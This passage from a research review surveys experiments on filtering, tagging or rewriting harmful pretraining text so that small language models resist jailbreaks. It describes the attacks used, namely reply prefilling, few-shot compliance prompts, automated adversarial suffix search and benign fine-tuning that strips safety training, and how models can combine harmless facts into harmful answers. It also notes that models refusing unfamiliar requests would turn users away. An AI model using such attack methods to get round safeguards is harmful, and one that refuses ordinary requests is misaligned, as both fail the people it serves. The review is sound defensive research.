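| Medium steering | 28.3 / 8.2 | 20.4 / 14.3 | 2.72 / 2.85 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 / 2.6 | 13.3 / 7.1 | 2.88 / 3.23 |
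| Supervised fine-tuning | 39.3 / 37.6 | 28.0 / 25.8 | 2.68 / 2.71 |
| DPO | 38.9 / 27.5 | 29.7 / 13.0 | 2.71 / 2.73 |

*Lower is better in every column.*

The model trained with 10% toxic text was more toxic than the clean model on both sets of prompts before any treatment, but less toxic after every treatment. With steering, toxicity fell as the share of 4chan text rose to 10%, then increased at higher shares but stayed below that of the steered clean model. Li and colleagues call 10% the sweet spot for models and corpora of this size and advise developers to find their own figure by experiment.

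Comparing the models at the same steering strength overstates the toxic model's advantage, because steering reduced its general ability more. Comparing settings with similar loss is fairer. On ToxiGen, the toxic model still does much better, since weak steering lowered its score to 16.3 at a loss of 2.65, while the clean model needed strong steering to reach 19.8 at a loss of 2.88. On Real Toxicity Prompts, the advantage mostly disappears, with the toxic model scoring 14.3 at a loss of 2.85 and the clean model 13.3 at 2.88.

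The DPO result may be more persuasive to developers, who routinely use such training. The toxic model's score on Real Toxicity Prompts was less than half the clean model's, at almost the same loss. With supervised fine-tuning, the benefit was only about two points.

Li and colleagues tested compliance with harmful requests, as distinct from toxic continuations, in only one smaller experiment. For each of 200 harmful requests, they used an automated search to find added text that would make the model comply. Without steering, this attack succeeded 80% of the time against the clean model and 82% against the toxic one. With strong steering, the rates fell to 46% and 38.5%, a difference of 15 requests that could be due to chance. Strong steering also raised the toxic model's loss to 3.23, so it may have failed to comply partly because it had become worse at writing any text.

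Li and colleagues give good evidence that, for toxic language in a small model, more exposure made toxicity somewhat easier to detect inside the model and often much easier to suppress. They do not show that exposure is necessary, because strong steering also more than halved the clean model's toxicity, though it made the model somewhat less fluent. Maini and colleagues found that a model pretrained only on the safest web pages complied with more harmful requests after benign fine-tuning than one pretrained on everything.

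### Refusing medical questions without medical text

Rathi and Radford tested whether the same would happen with a body of knowledge. They started with chat-trained models of 1.8 billion parameters that had been pretrained without medicine by the different filtering methods, along with an unfiltered baseline. They then fine-tuned each model to give one-sentence refusals to questions from HealthSearchQA, a collection of common medical search queries, and normal answers to questions from Alpaca, a general set of instructions.

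The researchers chose Alpaca partly because its questions are phrased like the medical ones, which makes it harder for a model to distinguish the two sets by sentence structure. They used a Claude model to remove medical questions from Alpaca. They repeated the fine-tuning with three random seeds and tested the models on questions from both sets that they had held out of fine-tuning. They used another Claude model to identify which answers were refusals.

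| Pretraining text | Refusals on new medical questions | Refusals on new Alpaca questions |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | Baseline | Baseline |
| Medical tokens replaced by a placeholder | About twice the baseline | No notable increase |
| Medical tokens present but masked from the loss | Slightly below the baseline | Almost none |
| Medical documents removed | Only slightly more often than on Alpaca questions | Nearly as often as on medical questions |

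The model with token removal was the best at learning to refuse medical questions, but it should have been the worst if a model had to read about medicine in pretraining first. The unfiltered model was a fairly weak baseline, however. If token removal doubled the refusal rate, the unfiltered model refused at most about half of the medical questions, even after training on similar ones, because the rate can't exceed 100%.

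Rathi and Radford report that token filtering makes this kind of control easier, but only removing tokens helped. Loss masking made little difference. Document filtering made control worse, since the model refused harmless questions almost as often as medical ones and so had not learned to tell them apart.

The refusal format affected that last result. In another version of the experiment, Rathi and Radford trained the models to answer medical questions with a single special refusal token instead of a sentence. Token removal again produced many more refusals than the baseline, and masking again roughly matched it. The document-filtered model now lagged only slightly and seldom refused Alpaca questions. Its trouble in the main experiment may therefore have come more from learning to write refusals in the right places than from an inability to recognize medicine.

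### Familiar and unfamiliar words

Rathi and Radford also fitted linear probes on about two million labeled tokens to check whether the filtered models could still internally distinguish medical tokens from non-medical ones. The probes on filtered models were only slightly less accurate than those on the baseline. Probes on small models with token filtering did worse, but the gap closed as the models grew.

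A model that has read almost no medical text can still distinguish it from other text. Rathi and Radford suggest that the model may not need a concept of medicine to do this, because it can separate words it was trained on from words it was not. Toxicity is different because toxic remarks consist largely of words that also appear in harmless ones. A filter that removes insults leaves most of their vocabulary in the corpus, so toxic combinations of those words don't stand out as unfamiliar.

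If this explanation is right and medical words merely look unfamiliar to a filtered model, the model should have trouble sorting them by subject. To test this, they fitted probes to distinguish neurology articles from infectious disease articles on medRxiv, a site for medical papers that have not yet been peer reviewed. Models trained with token filtering did substantially worse than the baseline at this task, although they separated either subject from non-medical text about as well as the baseline did. Models trained with document filtering did not show the same weakness.

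This result is expected if their explanation is right, but they tested only models with 61 million parameters, about a thirtieth the size of those in the refusal experiment. The gap in the broader test closed as models got larger, so the gap between medical subjects might also narrow.

The account could also explain why token removal made refusals easier to teach and loss masking did not. Removal keeps the model from seeing most medical words at all, while masking leaves them in the context, where they become partly familiar.

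Filtering whole documents separates medical text from other text less cleanly than filtering tokens. Rathi and Radford's token classifier found at least one medical token in about 77% of the documents in their corpus, while their document classifier flagged only 18% of documents as medical. Most documents with any medical tokens therefore stayed in. About half the tokens in the flagged documents were not medical, so the filter also removed a lot of ordinary text. The resulting model was still somewhat familiar with medical words, and probably less familiar with some non-medical subjects.

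Before refusal training, the models produced nonsense about medicine instead of declining, so unfamiliarity alone did not make them cautious. When Rathi and Radford asked how adults get botulism, the model trained with loss masking gave bullying, peer pressure and social media as causes. Refusal training seems to have taught the models to refuse questions containing unfamiliar words, and the filtering made those words easier to pick out.

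This gives developers only coarse control. A filtered model might learn to refuse all questions about two withheld subjects, but not learn to refuse one subject and attempt the other. Rathi and Radford accept this limit because a model trained on neither subject can't answer questions about either one well. Their argument is weaker when a user supplies the missing information in the prompt. The biology-filtered models of O'Brien and colleagues could use a passage on a subject withheld from their training data, and such a model would need to distinguish the passages it should help with from those it shouldn't.

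### Medicine or anything unfamiliar

Refusal training used some questions from HealthSearchQA, and the test used others. The experiment shows that a model can learn to refuse questions on a subject left out of pretraining if it later gets examples from that subject. Because refusal training covered medicine, the experiment can't show whether a model would refuse questions on a subject missing from both pretraining and refusal training.

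Recognizing harm may still require some exposure, but the medical questions the models saw in fine-tuning were enough. Someone who believes that models need exposure to harm could accept this result and still object to a developer who removes a subject from the pretraining corpus and then forgets to include it in the safety training.

Rathi and Radford's results also don't show whether the models learned to refuse medical questions or any question with enough unfamiliar words in it. Alpaca can't distinguish these possibilities because its questions cover subjects that were in the corpus. Questions about a harmless subject that was also withheld, such as beekeeping, could distinguish them, but Rathi and Radford withheld only medicine.

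If the paper's explanation is right, a model trained with token removal should refuse the beekeeping questions. If it tries to answer them, even badly, it has learned something specific to medicine. The unfiltered baseline should go through the same test, since a model that has read plenty about beekeeping might also refuse if refusal training had made it too cautious in general.

After release, a model that refuses requests because they are unfamiliar, rather than because they are harmful, would probably turn away people who ask about a new product, a recent event or a rare hobby. It might also comply with a dangerous request phrased in everyday words. If the model lacks the relevant knowledge, complying may do little harm, but the developer could no longer count on refusals as a second safeguard. However, the same model might also refuse requests about dangerous subjects that safety training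 didn't cover, as long as those subjects were also missing from the pretraining corpus.

### Knowledge and propensity

O'Brien and colleagues found that filtering dangerous biology out of a model's training text made that knowledge hard to restore, but Li and colleagues and Maini and colleagues had reported that models trained on cleaner text could be less robust to some attacks. O'Brien and colleagues propose that both findings are right, because a model may need to understand a harmful propensity to resist it but can't supply precise knowledge it never learned.

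They call this speculation, but they tested part of it on two instruction-tuned models from Maini and colleagues, each with 1.7 billion parameters. One was trained on ordinary text and the other on text filtered for toxic and harmful content. If filtering barely changes propensities, attacks should work about as easily on the filtered model as on the other.

O'Brien and colleagues attacked the models in several ways and tested them on 250 harmful requests. One was a few-shot attack, in which the prompt contains examples of an assistant complying with harmful requests, followed by a new request. They also searched for a piece of text that would make a model comply with many requests, altered the models' activations directly, and fine-tuned the models on 3,900 examples of compliance for about 1,200 steps.

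On average, the filtered models were only slightly more resistant to fine-tuning than the unfiltered ones and substantially more vulnerable to the few-shot attack. Both largely withstood the text search and the changes to their activations, so those attacks were of little use for judging filtering. Circuit breaking worked well on both. That is nearly the reverse of the biology results, in which filtered models withstood fine-tuning much better than models with circuit breaking did.

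The contrast fits the hypothesis, but much else differed between the experiments. The biology models had about four times as many parameters and no chat training, and their filter targeted a narrow scientific field rather than a wide range of harmful content. O'Brien and colleagues warn against assuming that results from such small models apply to large ones.

The scoring also mixed propensity with capability. GPT-4o graded each answer on whether the model refused, how correct the answer was and how specific it was, so a model that attempted a harmful task and got it wrong would score lower than one that did it well. Scoring only whether the model tried to comply would have matched the hypothesis better.

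### Evidence that would count against the distinction

A filter that durably changed a propensity would be the most direct counterexample. The hypothesis would be wrong about toxicity if researchers removed hostile language from a corpus as thoroughly as O'Brien and colleagues removed dual-use biology, and the resulting model stayed polite through 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on abuse. The earlier failures might then have come from filters that missed some hostile text. Li and colleagues did not run this test. Even their cleanest corpus contained some toxic text, and they never tried to restore toxicity by fine-tuning.

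Rathi and Radford expect their results to extend to propensities. They suggest that developers could filter text to change a model's character, to make it less inclined towards dangerous behavior, or to keep it from learning how AI evaluations work. They report no experiment on this. Their view conflicts with the hypothesis of O'Brien and colleagues, at least for the first two uses.

Knowledge that survived careful filtering would count against the other half. Medicine already causes some difficulty because it is as precise as dual-use biology, but in Rathi and Radford's tests document filtering made it only a little harder to restore than unlearning did. O'Brien and colleagues could reasonably reply that their hypothesis concerns knowledge from a small subset of documents, whereas medical words appear in most of the corpus. But that reply makes how widely a subject is spread through the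 corpus at least as important as how precise the knowledge is.

Rathi and Radford's refusal experiment doesn't fit neatly on either side, because it removed knowledge but measured refusals, and O'Brien and colleagues class attempted compliance with harmful requests as a propensity. Removing tokens made refusal easier to teach, which one would not expect if models must understand harm to resist it. The most likely explanation is that refusal training created the behavior, while filtering made the medical questions easier to recognize.

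If so, whether filtering helps or hinders refusal training may depend on vocabulary rather than on the distinction between knowledge and propensity. The two usually go together, since virology has its own terms and rudeness mostly does not, but researchers could test them separately. Advice on running a romance scam is practical knowledge expressed almost entirely in everyday words. Researchers could filter it from a corpus and then train the model to refuse requests for it. If Rathi and Radford are right about unfamiliar words, filtering should not help the model learn to refuse these requests, and might make it harder. Racial slurs are the opposite case, because they are toxic but easy to identify by the word alone. A model that had never been trained on a slur might learn quite easily to refuse prompts containing one, but still fail to recognize an insult that used only ordinary words.

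## Marking or rewriting harmful text instead of removing it

Deleting harmful text from a corpus also deletes everything else a model could have learned from it. A page full of insults may contain some history, and a page about breaking into computers may explain how ordinary networks work. Some researchers therefore keep such text and either mark the harmful parts or have another model rewrite them.

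Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) tested an early version of this approach in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*. They argued that filtering makes models less capable when good text is already scarce, and that less varied training data can make models less robust and more socially biased. They wanted the model to learn from undesirable text without imitating it.

### Scoring the training text

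Korbak and colleagues called their method pretraining with human feedback, though a program rather than people judged the training text. The program, a *reward model*, gave each segment of text a number estimating how much people would like it. A segment was a sentence, or a line of computer code.

The experiment covered three tasks. For toxicity, Detoxify, a small classifier trained on online comments, gave lower scores to sentences that were more likely to be toxic. For personal information, a detector counted names, email addresses, phone numbers and similar details. For code, a style checker counted violations of PEP8, the Python style guide.

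The models had 124 million parameters and the same design as the smallest GPT-2. Each trained on 3.32 billion tokens. The tokens came from 1.95 million documents in the Pile, a public text collection, for the first two tasks, and from 1.5 million Python files for the third.

The researchers compared ordinary pretraining with five ways of using the scores:

| Method | Treatment of low-scoring text | Result |
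|---|---|---|
| Filtering | Drop documents with a low average score and repeat the others | Best or second best at reducing unwanted text, but the largest loss of capability on two of the three tasks |
| Conditional training | Keep it, but put a "bad" mark in front of it | Best overall trade-off |
| Unlikelihood training | Train the model to make its tokens less probable | Large reduction in toxicity, small reductions on the other tasks |
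| Reward-weighted regression | Give it less weight in training | Slight reduction, with a clear loss of capability |
| Advantage-weighted regression | Weight it by how far its score differs from the score the model predicted | Much the same as reward-weighted regression |

### Conditional training

In conditional training, the researchers put a control token before every segment. If a document has segments $x^1, \dots, x^n$, training maximizes

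$$\log \pi_\theta(c^1, x^1, c^2, x^2, \dots, c^n, x^n), \qquad c^i = \begin{cases} \text{good} & \text{if } R(x^i) \ge t \\ \text{bad} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ is the probability the model assigns to the marked document, $R(x^i)$ is the segment's score, and $t$ is a threshold the researchers chose.

Suppose a forum post has a helpful sentence followed by an insult. The researchers put a "good" mark before the helpful sentence and a "bad" mark before the insult. The model learns to predict both sentences, and also learns which mark each kind of sentence follows. To generate text, the researchers start the model with a "good" mark. They found that marking each segment worked much better than marking whole documents, which earlier researchers had done.

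Each model then wrote 4,096 short texts without any other prompt. The average toxicity score with conditional training was 0.0011, less than a tenth of the 0.0141 with ordinary pretraining. The conditional model was also slightly better at predicting the last word of a passage, and about as good on a set of language-understanding tests after further training. However, its writing was somewhat less varied, and the version trained on code solved fewer programming problems than the ordinary model.

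One weakness of these results is that Detoxify both marked the training text and graded the output. If Detoxify misses a certain kind of insult, the model learns that kind of insult as "good" text, and Detoxify misses it again in the test.

### Adversarial prompts and late feedback

To test whether the improvement would hold up under attack, the researchers had InstructGPT, an OpenAI model, write prompts meant to draw out bad replies. Starting from human-written prompts, it wrote 20 more in each round, with four earlier prompts as examples. The selection of examples favored prompts that had worked best. After ten rounds, the conditional model's replies still scored up to ten times better than the ordinary model's on toxicity and personal information. Unlikelihood training held up even better on toxicity, but worst of all on personal information.

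None of the methods stopped the attack. Replies were still getting worse after ten rounds, so a more persistent attacker would probably have done more damage.

Korbak and colleagues also tested whether developers could add the feedback later in pretraining. They took ordinary models that had completed 50% or 90% of pretraining and used feedback only for the remaining tokens. On personal information, where lower is better, a model given feedback throughout scored 0.0013, compared with 0.0018 for the model given it for the second half and 0.0023 for the model given it for the last tenth. It took ten rounds of attack to make the full-feedback model as bad as a late-feedback model was after one.

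The late-feedback models differed in both how much marked text they saw and when they saw it, so the experiment can't show that early feedback is better than the same amount of late feedback. Korbak and colleagues conclude that alignment depends closely on the quantity of feedback. Still, late feedback got a larger share of training in this comparison than it usually does, since developers typically use less than 2% of the training budget for fine-tuning.

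Of the four cases in the grid, conditional training fits the one where the domain is in the corpus and covered by safety training. The safety training consists of marks on the toxic sentences the model reads in pretraining. Only the prompts were new at test time. The filtered model had most of the toxic text removed but received no other safety training, so its results can't show whether such training generalizes.

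Marking also leaves harmful knowledge in the model. Anyone who downloads a conditionally trained model can prompt it with the "bad" mark to elicit harmful text. This may not matter much for insults, but it would make marking a poor replacement for the filters that O'Brien and colleagues used on dual-use biology.

### Keeping the marks out of the user's reach

An ordinary model has to infer from the words so far what kind of text it is continuing. Castillo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Steerable by Design*, describe this with a formula that amounts to the following:

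$$P(w) = \sum_k P(k)\, P(w \mid k)$$

Here $w$ is the next token and $k$ is the kind of text, such as an encyclopedia article or a forum post. All the probabilities are conditional on the text so far, and $P(k)$ is the probability the model assigns to each kind. Whoever writes the prompt can change $P(k)$, so a few sentences in the style of a forum post can lead the model to continue in that style. If the developer supplies $k$ directly, the model doesn't need to infer it from the text.

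This may explain why a "good" mark helped against adversarial prompts. But that mark was one token in the same stream as the attacker's words. Castillo and colleagues instead fed the marks through a separate part of the network, which the rest of the model can read from but can't change. They also replaced the good/bad choice with 844 controls for features of the text, derived from a sparse autoencoder.

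They tested whether an attacker could make a model drop a concept it had been told to include in its replies. When another language model wrote the attacks, their 3-billion-parameter model kept 92% of its score for including the concept. Two other models of similar size, given the concept in an ordinary prompt, kept 26% and 19%. An older model they had fine-tuned to follow such prompts kept 85%, but it failed far more often against an attacker trained by reinforcement learning.

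The fairest comparison used smaller models, with about 400 million parameters, trained on the same data with and without the separate channel. On a scale from 0 to 2, the model with the channel still scored at least 1.25 after each attack on its input, while the model without it scored at most 0.83. Attacks that directly altered the model's internal activations weakened the control about as much as they weakened other methods.

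The separate channel makes an instruction harder to override, but Castillo and colleagues measured control over concepts in general and did not test refusals. They also did not withhold a subject to test whether the control would extend to it.

### How Maini and colleagues prepared their corpus

Maini and colleagues combined marking with rewriting and several other changes to the corpus. The resulting models, called SafeLM, have 1.7 billion parameters, about 14 times as many as those of Korbak and colleagues.

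Two scorers first rated web documents for safety from 0, the safest, to 5. One was a small classifier trained on about 10,000 documents labelled by a GPT-4 model. The other was Qwen 2.5, a 7-billion-parameter language model that followed written scoring instructions. Each document received the higher of the two scores to reduce the chance of missing harmful text, though this also gave more harmless text a high score.

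Llama 3.1 8B, which the researchers tried as a scorer, mistakenly gave a 4 to an article about a student who had built sunglasses with an automatic shade. Its stated reason was "suggestion of self-harm and potential radiation exposure".

The researchers kept documents with a score of 0 as they were and treated the others according to their scores:

- Llama 3.1 8B rewrote documents with scores from 1 to 3. It used 12 different prompts, which asked for formats such as podcasts and classroom lectures. The new text had to explain why the material was sensitive, and each sentence had to be safe when read alone. The rewritten collection contains more than 100 billion tokens.
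- Documents with scores of 4 or 5 became conversations in which someone makes a harmful request and an assistant refuses, explains why and sometimes suggests an alternative. The requests cover subjects such as malware, fraud, harassment and privacy violations. The researchers often replaced the labels "User" and "Assistant" with personal names or with roles such as student and teacher.
- Llama then turned the refusal conversations into articles with a moral lesson, so that the model would also meet these principles outside conversations.

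The final step inserted a special token, called a harmfulness tag, at random places in unsafe text. The tags made up about 5% of the text's length, which worked better than 3% or 10%. Unlike Korbak and colleagues' marks, the tag has no "good" counterpart, and nobody puts it in the prompt. The model learns to predict the tag when text is harmful, and a method called SafeBeam uses that prediction as a warning.

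SafeBeam is a variant of beam search, in which a model extends several possible continuations of its answer in parallel. At each step, SafeBeam checks the probability the model assigns to the harmfulness tag as the next token in each continuation. It discards the half of the continuations with the highest tag probability, then keeps the most likely continuations from the rest.

### Safety before and after fine-tuning

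Maini and colleagues gave all their models nearly the same post-training, which included examples of refusals, and then tested them on four public collections of harmful requests. They also tested the models before post-training by giving them the beginnings of harmful texts to complete. In that test, the attack success rate was 44% for the ordinary model and 11% for the safety-pretrained model.

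After post-training, the models looked about equally safe. The differences returned when the researchers fine-tuned the models on GSM8K, a set of school math problems. This benign fine-tuning undid much of the ordinary model's safety training.

The researchers then trained a series of models to see how much each change to the corpus contributed:

| Pretraining text | Attack success after mathematics fine-tuning | Average on nine general tests |
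|---|---|---|
| All the original text | 38.8% | 42.8% |
| Only text with a score of 0 | 43.8% | 42.7% |
| Score 0 plus rewritten text | 33.6% | 43.5% |
| The same plus refusal conversations | 25.1% | Not reported |
| The same plus moral education | 20.0% | 42.9% |

The model pretrained on only the safest text was the least safe. Maini and colleagues explain that it had never seen unsafe patterns and so hadn't learned how to respond to them. But it did see harmful requests, along with refusals, in post-training. A more careful explanation is that it learned these refusals less durably than the other models did, since it lost more of them during fine-tuning on mathematics.

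Rathi and Radford's models learned to refuse medical questions more readily when medical tokens were missing from pretraining, so the safe-only result doesn't hold for every kind of removal. Vocabulary may again explain the difference, because safe text about computers contains many words that also appear in requests for malware.

Moral education lowered the rate by 5.1 points, compared with 8.5 for the refusal conversations and 10.2 for the rewritten text (measured from the safe-only model), although Maini and colleagues say moral education brought the largest gain. The order also matters because each addition was measured against a model that already included the earlier ones. The moral articles might have lowered the rate more if the researchers had added them first.

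Scores on general tests barely changed. The researchers also tried 300 harmless requests that sound harmful and found no increase in unnecessary refusals, although elsewhere in the paper they mention a modest loss of helpfulness.

### Why the headline figure is lower

Maini and colleagues report in their abstract that safety pretraining reduces attack success from 38.8% to 8.4%. The 38.8% matches the table's figure for the ordinary model, so both numbers in the abstract appear to describe models after the mathematics fine-tuning. The table ends at 20.0% because it covers only changes to the content of the corpus and leaves out the harmfulness tags.

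In a separate experiment, a model pretrained with tags had a reported rate of about 8%. The tags and SafeBeam together most likely account for the remaining fall from 20.0% to 8.4%. If so, the 8.4% figure depends partly on how the model generates its answers, and a developer who trains on the same corpus but uses ordinary decoding shouldn't expect to match it. Someone who downloads the model can also switch SafeBeam off.

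Maini and colleagues also tried adding the tags only in fine-tuning, after standard pretraining, and the attack success rate was about 30%. This agrees with the earlier finding that late feedback works less well. However, if the model with the 8% rate was also trained on the rewritten text, refusals and moral education, its advantage doesn't come from the early tags alone.

### What was new in the SafeLM tests

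The full SafeLM recipe belongs in the same cell of the grid as conditional training. The corpus contains rewritten or tagged text on the harmful subjects, and both the refusal conversations and the post-training data cover them. The wording of the test requests and the fine-tuning on mathematics were new. A model that still refuses to write malware after this fine-tuning has retained its trained behavior under new conditions, but hasn't extended it to a subject absent from its training.

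The model trained only on text with a score of 0 comes closer to the case where a domain is withheld but still covered by safety training. But filtering by safety score doesn't remove a whole subject, since a lecture on network security could score 0 and stay in the corpus while a guide to attacking a network would be removed.

### Whether rewriting is better than deletion

In the SafeLM experiment, adding rewritten text lowered attack success, but the experiment changed both the amount of material and how it was presented. A comparison in *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* (2026) better isolates the effect of rewriting, but it used very small models trained on small corpora and measured social bias instead of compliance with harmful requests.

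About 3.4% of the sentences in the corpus were toxic or hateful. In one version of the corpus, Llama 3.3 70B rewrote these sentences while preserving their meaning, and the researchers discarded the few it couldn't clean up. In another, they deleted all the toxic sentences. Deletion reduced bias significantly but made the model slightly less capable. Rewriting made the model slightly more capable but reduced bias surprisingly little.

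The researchers also deleted the same number of non-toxic sentences from another copy of the corpus. This caused a similar loss of capability but not the same fall in bias, so the fall came from removing toxicity rather than shrinking the corpus. They suggest rewriting may have helped less because the Llama model introduced its own style and biases into the text.

SafeLM might have a similar problem, since Llama 3.1 8B wrote so much of its corpus. Rewriting less is one way to limit this. In *Detoxification for LLM*, Shao, Wang and colleagues (2026) had a model find and replace only the toxic parts of a passage. They report that models trained on the cleaned text produced less toxic output and that the text remained useful for training.

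These results are compatible with the SafeLM ablation. Deleting prejudiced text may be the better way to reduce prejudice, while lasting refusals may require text that shows how to handle harmful requests.

### When to introduce the changes

Maini and colleagues applied their changes from the start of pretraining. In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (Sam, Goyal and colleagues, 2026), several of the same researchers later asked whether that was the best time. They again trained 1.7-billion-parameter models, each on 600 billion tokens.

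The models differed in when the rewritten text and refusals first appeared. One model received them from the beginning, one after 20% of the tokens and one after 60%. The two delayed models trained only on safe text until then. Sam and colleagues describe a fourth model, which trained only on safe text throughout, as starting at 100%. They ran the experiment with and without harmfulness tags and gave every model the same post-training.

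They also compared two ways of generating answers. In ordinary decoding, the model picked each token at random from the ten most probable, with more probable tokens chosen more often. The other method was SafeBeam. The best starting point turned out to depend on the decoding method and on the test:

| Test | Best start with ordinary decoding | Best start with SafeBeam |
|---|---|---|
| Before post-training | 20% or 60% | 0% |
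| After post-training | 20% or 60% | 0% |
| After mathematics fine-tuning | About 20% | 0% |
| Under an optimized attack | Little difference | 20% or 60% |

In the other tests, SafeBeam worked best with tags from the beginning, but it worked much better with a delayed start against the optimized attack, an automated search for added text that makes the model comply. A developer who expects users to attack the model might therefore choose a different schedule from one who is mainly worried about later fine-tuning.

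The model trained only on safe text was the least safe before post-training under ordinary decoding. This result fits the SafeLM ablation but is not fully independent confirmation, because the two studies share researchers, data and a model design. Sam and colleagues treat this model as equivalent to earlier work that filtered out all unsafe content, citing O'Brien and colleagues. That overstates the similarity, because O'Brien and colleagues removed one narrow scientific subject and tested whether the knowledge came back.

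### Side effects of an early start

Under ordinary decoding, models with an early start were slightly more willing to answer harmless requests. With SafeBeam, they refused such requests somewhat more often, but their answers were more helpful.

Starting early didn't seem to make the models less capable. The average score on seven general tests was 37.2% for the model that started at once, 36.7% for a start at 20%, 35.6% for a start at 60% and 36.1% for the model trained on safe text only. Most of the variation came from TriviaQA, a test of factual knowledge, on which the model that started at once scored 12.7% and the model trained on safe text only scored 6.0%.

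In the SafeLM study, rewriting text did not appear to preserve facts better than filtering it. The model trained only on the safest text scored 34.6% on TriviaQA, and the model with all the additions to the corpus scored 33.3%. These scores are much higher than the other study's, which suggests that the two studies ran the test differently.

Sam and colleagues also fitted linear probes to measure how well the models' activations separated safe text from unsafe text. The separation was clearest in the models trained on tagged text from the beginning, but these were not the safest models under ordinary decoding, perhaps because ordinary decoding doesn't use the distinction. SafeBeam uses it by checking the probability of the tag.

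As in the 4chan experiment described earlier, the benefit of exposure to harmful text depended heavily on what the researchers did afterwards.

### Timing or amount

Sam and colleagues suggest that early safety training may interfere with learning the basics of language, leaving the model with shallow rules. A model that already has stable concepts might learn more deeply from the same training. For SafeBeam, they suggest that longer training gives the model a more reliable link between the tag and harmful content. They present these as hypotheses, which the experiment doesn't test.

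It also doesn't fully separate timing from amount. A model that starts at 0% trains on the mixture containing the safety material for all 600 billion tokens, compared with 480 billion for one that starts at 20% and 240 billion for one that starts at 60%. Sam and colleagues acknowledge the difference but point out that the models with the most safety material weren't always the safest, so amount alone can't explain the results.

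That argument rules out the idea that more is always better, but an intermediate amount could still be best. In the 4chan experiment, 10% toxic text worked better than 0% or 25%, even though timing played no part. An experiment could separate the effects of amount and timing by giving two models the same quantity of safety material, with one model seeing it throughout pretraining and the other only in the last 80%. Several training runs for each schedule would also help, because the reported variation in attack success comes from repeated sampling of answers.

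Most of these models stay in the same cell of the grid when the schedule changes. The models whose schedules started at 0%, 20% or 60% all saw the harmful subjects in pretraining, and the refusals in their pretraining and post-training data covered those subjects. The safe-only model saw no harmful treatments of the subjects but received the same safety examples in post-training. Requests for malware or fraud were already familiar to the models, although attack strings and mathematics problems were new.

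The materials for a stricter test largely exist, since the researchers already know which kinds of harm their refusal conversations cover. They could remove everything about hacking from the web text, the rewritten text, the refusal conversations, the moral articles and the post-training data, while leaving fraud and harassment in all of them. They could then train a model on the rest and ask it to help break into a computer. If the model refused but still attempted questions about a harmless subject that they had also removed, it would have generalized its refusals to a subject that none of its safety training mentioned.

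## How unsafe answers can arise from safe training text

When Maini and colleagues rewrote harmful web pages for SafeLM, they required every sentence to be safe when read alone. A model trained on such text may still be able to combine safe sentences into an unsafe answer. One page might mention that a garden plant contains a certain toxin, and another that the toxin stops the heart. A model trained on both may be able to name the plant when someone asks for a way to kill. A single fact may also be enough, since a model trained on a leaflet that warns of a drug's fatal side effect may be able to name that drug when asked for one that kills. A filter that judges each sentence or document separately would keep all of this text, because none of it is harmful.

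### Inference from scattered facts

Researchers call this ability *out-of-context reasoning* because the model draws on facts from its training rather than from its context (the prompt). In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024) tested whether a model could use it to recover knowledge that a developer had censored. As a harmless stand-in for such knowledge, they hid the names of five cities. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5, an OpenAI chat model, on text that identified these cities only by number and gave distances and compass directions between them and known cities. For example, "City 50337" was Paris, and one training example gave its distance from Santiago as 11,800 kilometers. The researchers used only known cities at least 2,000 kilometers away and added random errors of up to 200 kilometers to the distances, so that no single example identified a hidden city.

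The model trained on about 5,000 examples for each place. When the researchers asked which city a number stood for, it named the right one 56% of the time, averaged over ten fine-tuned models. The prompt contained no distances, and the model answered without writing out any reasoning. It could also use what it had inferred. Given one food from the right country and four from nearby countries, it assigned the right food an average probability of 57%, compared with 20% for guessing. When the researchers put up to 200 of the examples in the prompt of a model without this fine-tuning, it did no better than their baseline. This suggests that the fine-tuned model had worked out the cities during training rather than when asked.

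Solving the puzzle was easier than recovering a dangerous fact would be. The model already knew where Paris is, and its instructions explained that a company had given real cities code numbers. All the fine-tuning text concerned the puzzle, whereas clues to a dangerous fact would be scattered among many unrelated documents. Even so, the model tended to favor famous places, answering Istanbul when the hidden city was Ankara. Treutlein and colleagues thought that 2024 models were unlikely to make the much more complex inferences that would matter for safety. But GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks they gave to both, so more capable models may be better at such inferences.

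In another experiment, Treutlein and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on the inputs and outputs of simple functions such as *x* + 14. The model could often state the function, and it could also work out an input from an output, although it had only trained on the opposite order. Earlier research had found a *reversal curse*, in which a model that learns a relationship in one order can't produce it in the other. The researchers suggest that the curse didn't apply here because the functions were simple and the model already knew how to invert functions, while the curse concerns arbitrary relationships between new names. The relationship between a drug's name and its side effect is also arbitrary, so if they are right, a model trained on warnings that name the drug first should have trouble going from the side effect to the drug.

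### An invented world of drugs

In *Beyond Safe Data*, Li and colleagues tested whether a model trained only on safe text could still give unsafe answers. They needed a corpus with no unsafe statements, which filtering real text cannot guarantee, so they invented MedSafetyWorld, a set of imaginary drugs (compounds) and their health effects (outcomes). A program built compound names like "fluloririn" from drug-like syllables and outcomes like "recurring light sensitivity" from medical phrases. In the main version, it randomly linked 10,000 compounds to 1,500 outcomes and marked some outcomes as unsafe. Most links connect one compound to one outcome, but some outcomes require a pair of compounds.

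Take an imaginary compound, tarvolexin, that relieves headaches but also causes heart failure. The corpus could describe it in four ways:

| | Safe outcome | Unsafe outcome |
|---|---|---|
| **From compound to outcome** | "Tarvolexin relieves headaches." | "Tarvolexin causes heart failure." |
| **From outcome to compound** | "To relieve a headache, use tarvolexin." | "To bring on heart failure, use tarvolexin." |

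Only the statement in the bottom right counts as unsafe, because it tells someone how to cause a given harm. Li and colleagues treat the warning above it as harmless because a patient may need it, and because a model must know that a drug is dangerous in order to avoid recommending it. They add that anyone can find a drug's effects with a search engine.

A separate model with 135 million parameters was trained on each version of the corpus, using about 2.5 billion tokens. The first version left out the unsafe statements. In another, they were rewritten to describe the outcome as dangerous. A third left out both the unsafe statements and the warnings, so it never mentioned an unsafe outcome. A fourth added short safety judgments, called reflections, to the text of the first version.

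The researchers then attacked the models in two ways. In one, they prefilled the model's reply with either "the" or a tag marking the reply as safe, and counted whichever worked better. In the other, they fine-tuned the model on 5,000 harmless examples from the same world. An attack succeeded only if the model named a compound that really causes the harm.

| Treatment of the corpus | Attack success, prefilling | Attack success, after harmless fine-tuning |
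|---|---|---|
| Unsafe statements removed | 30.6% | 43.2% |
| Unsafe statements rewritten | 43.0% | 62.0% |
| All mention of unsafe outcomes removed | Near zero | Near zero |
| Unsafe statements removed, reflections added | 7.6% | 2.2% |

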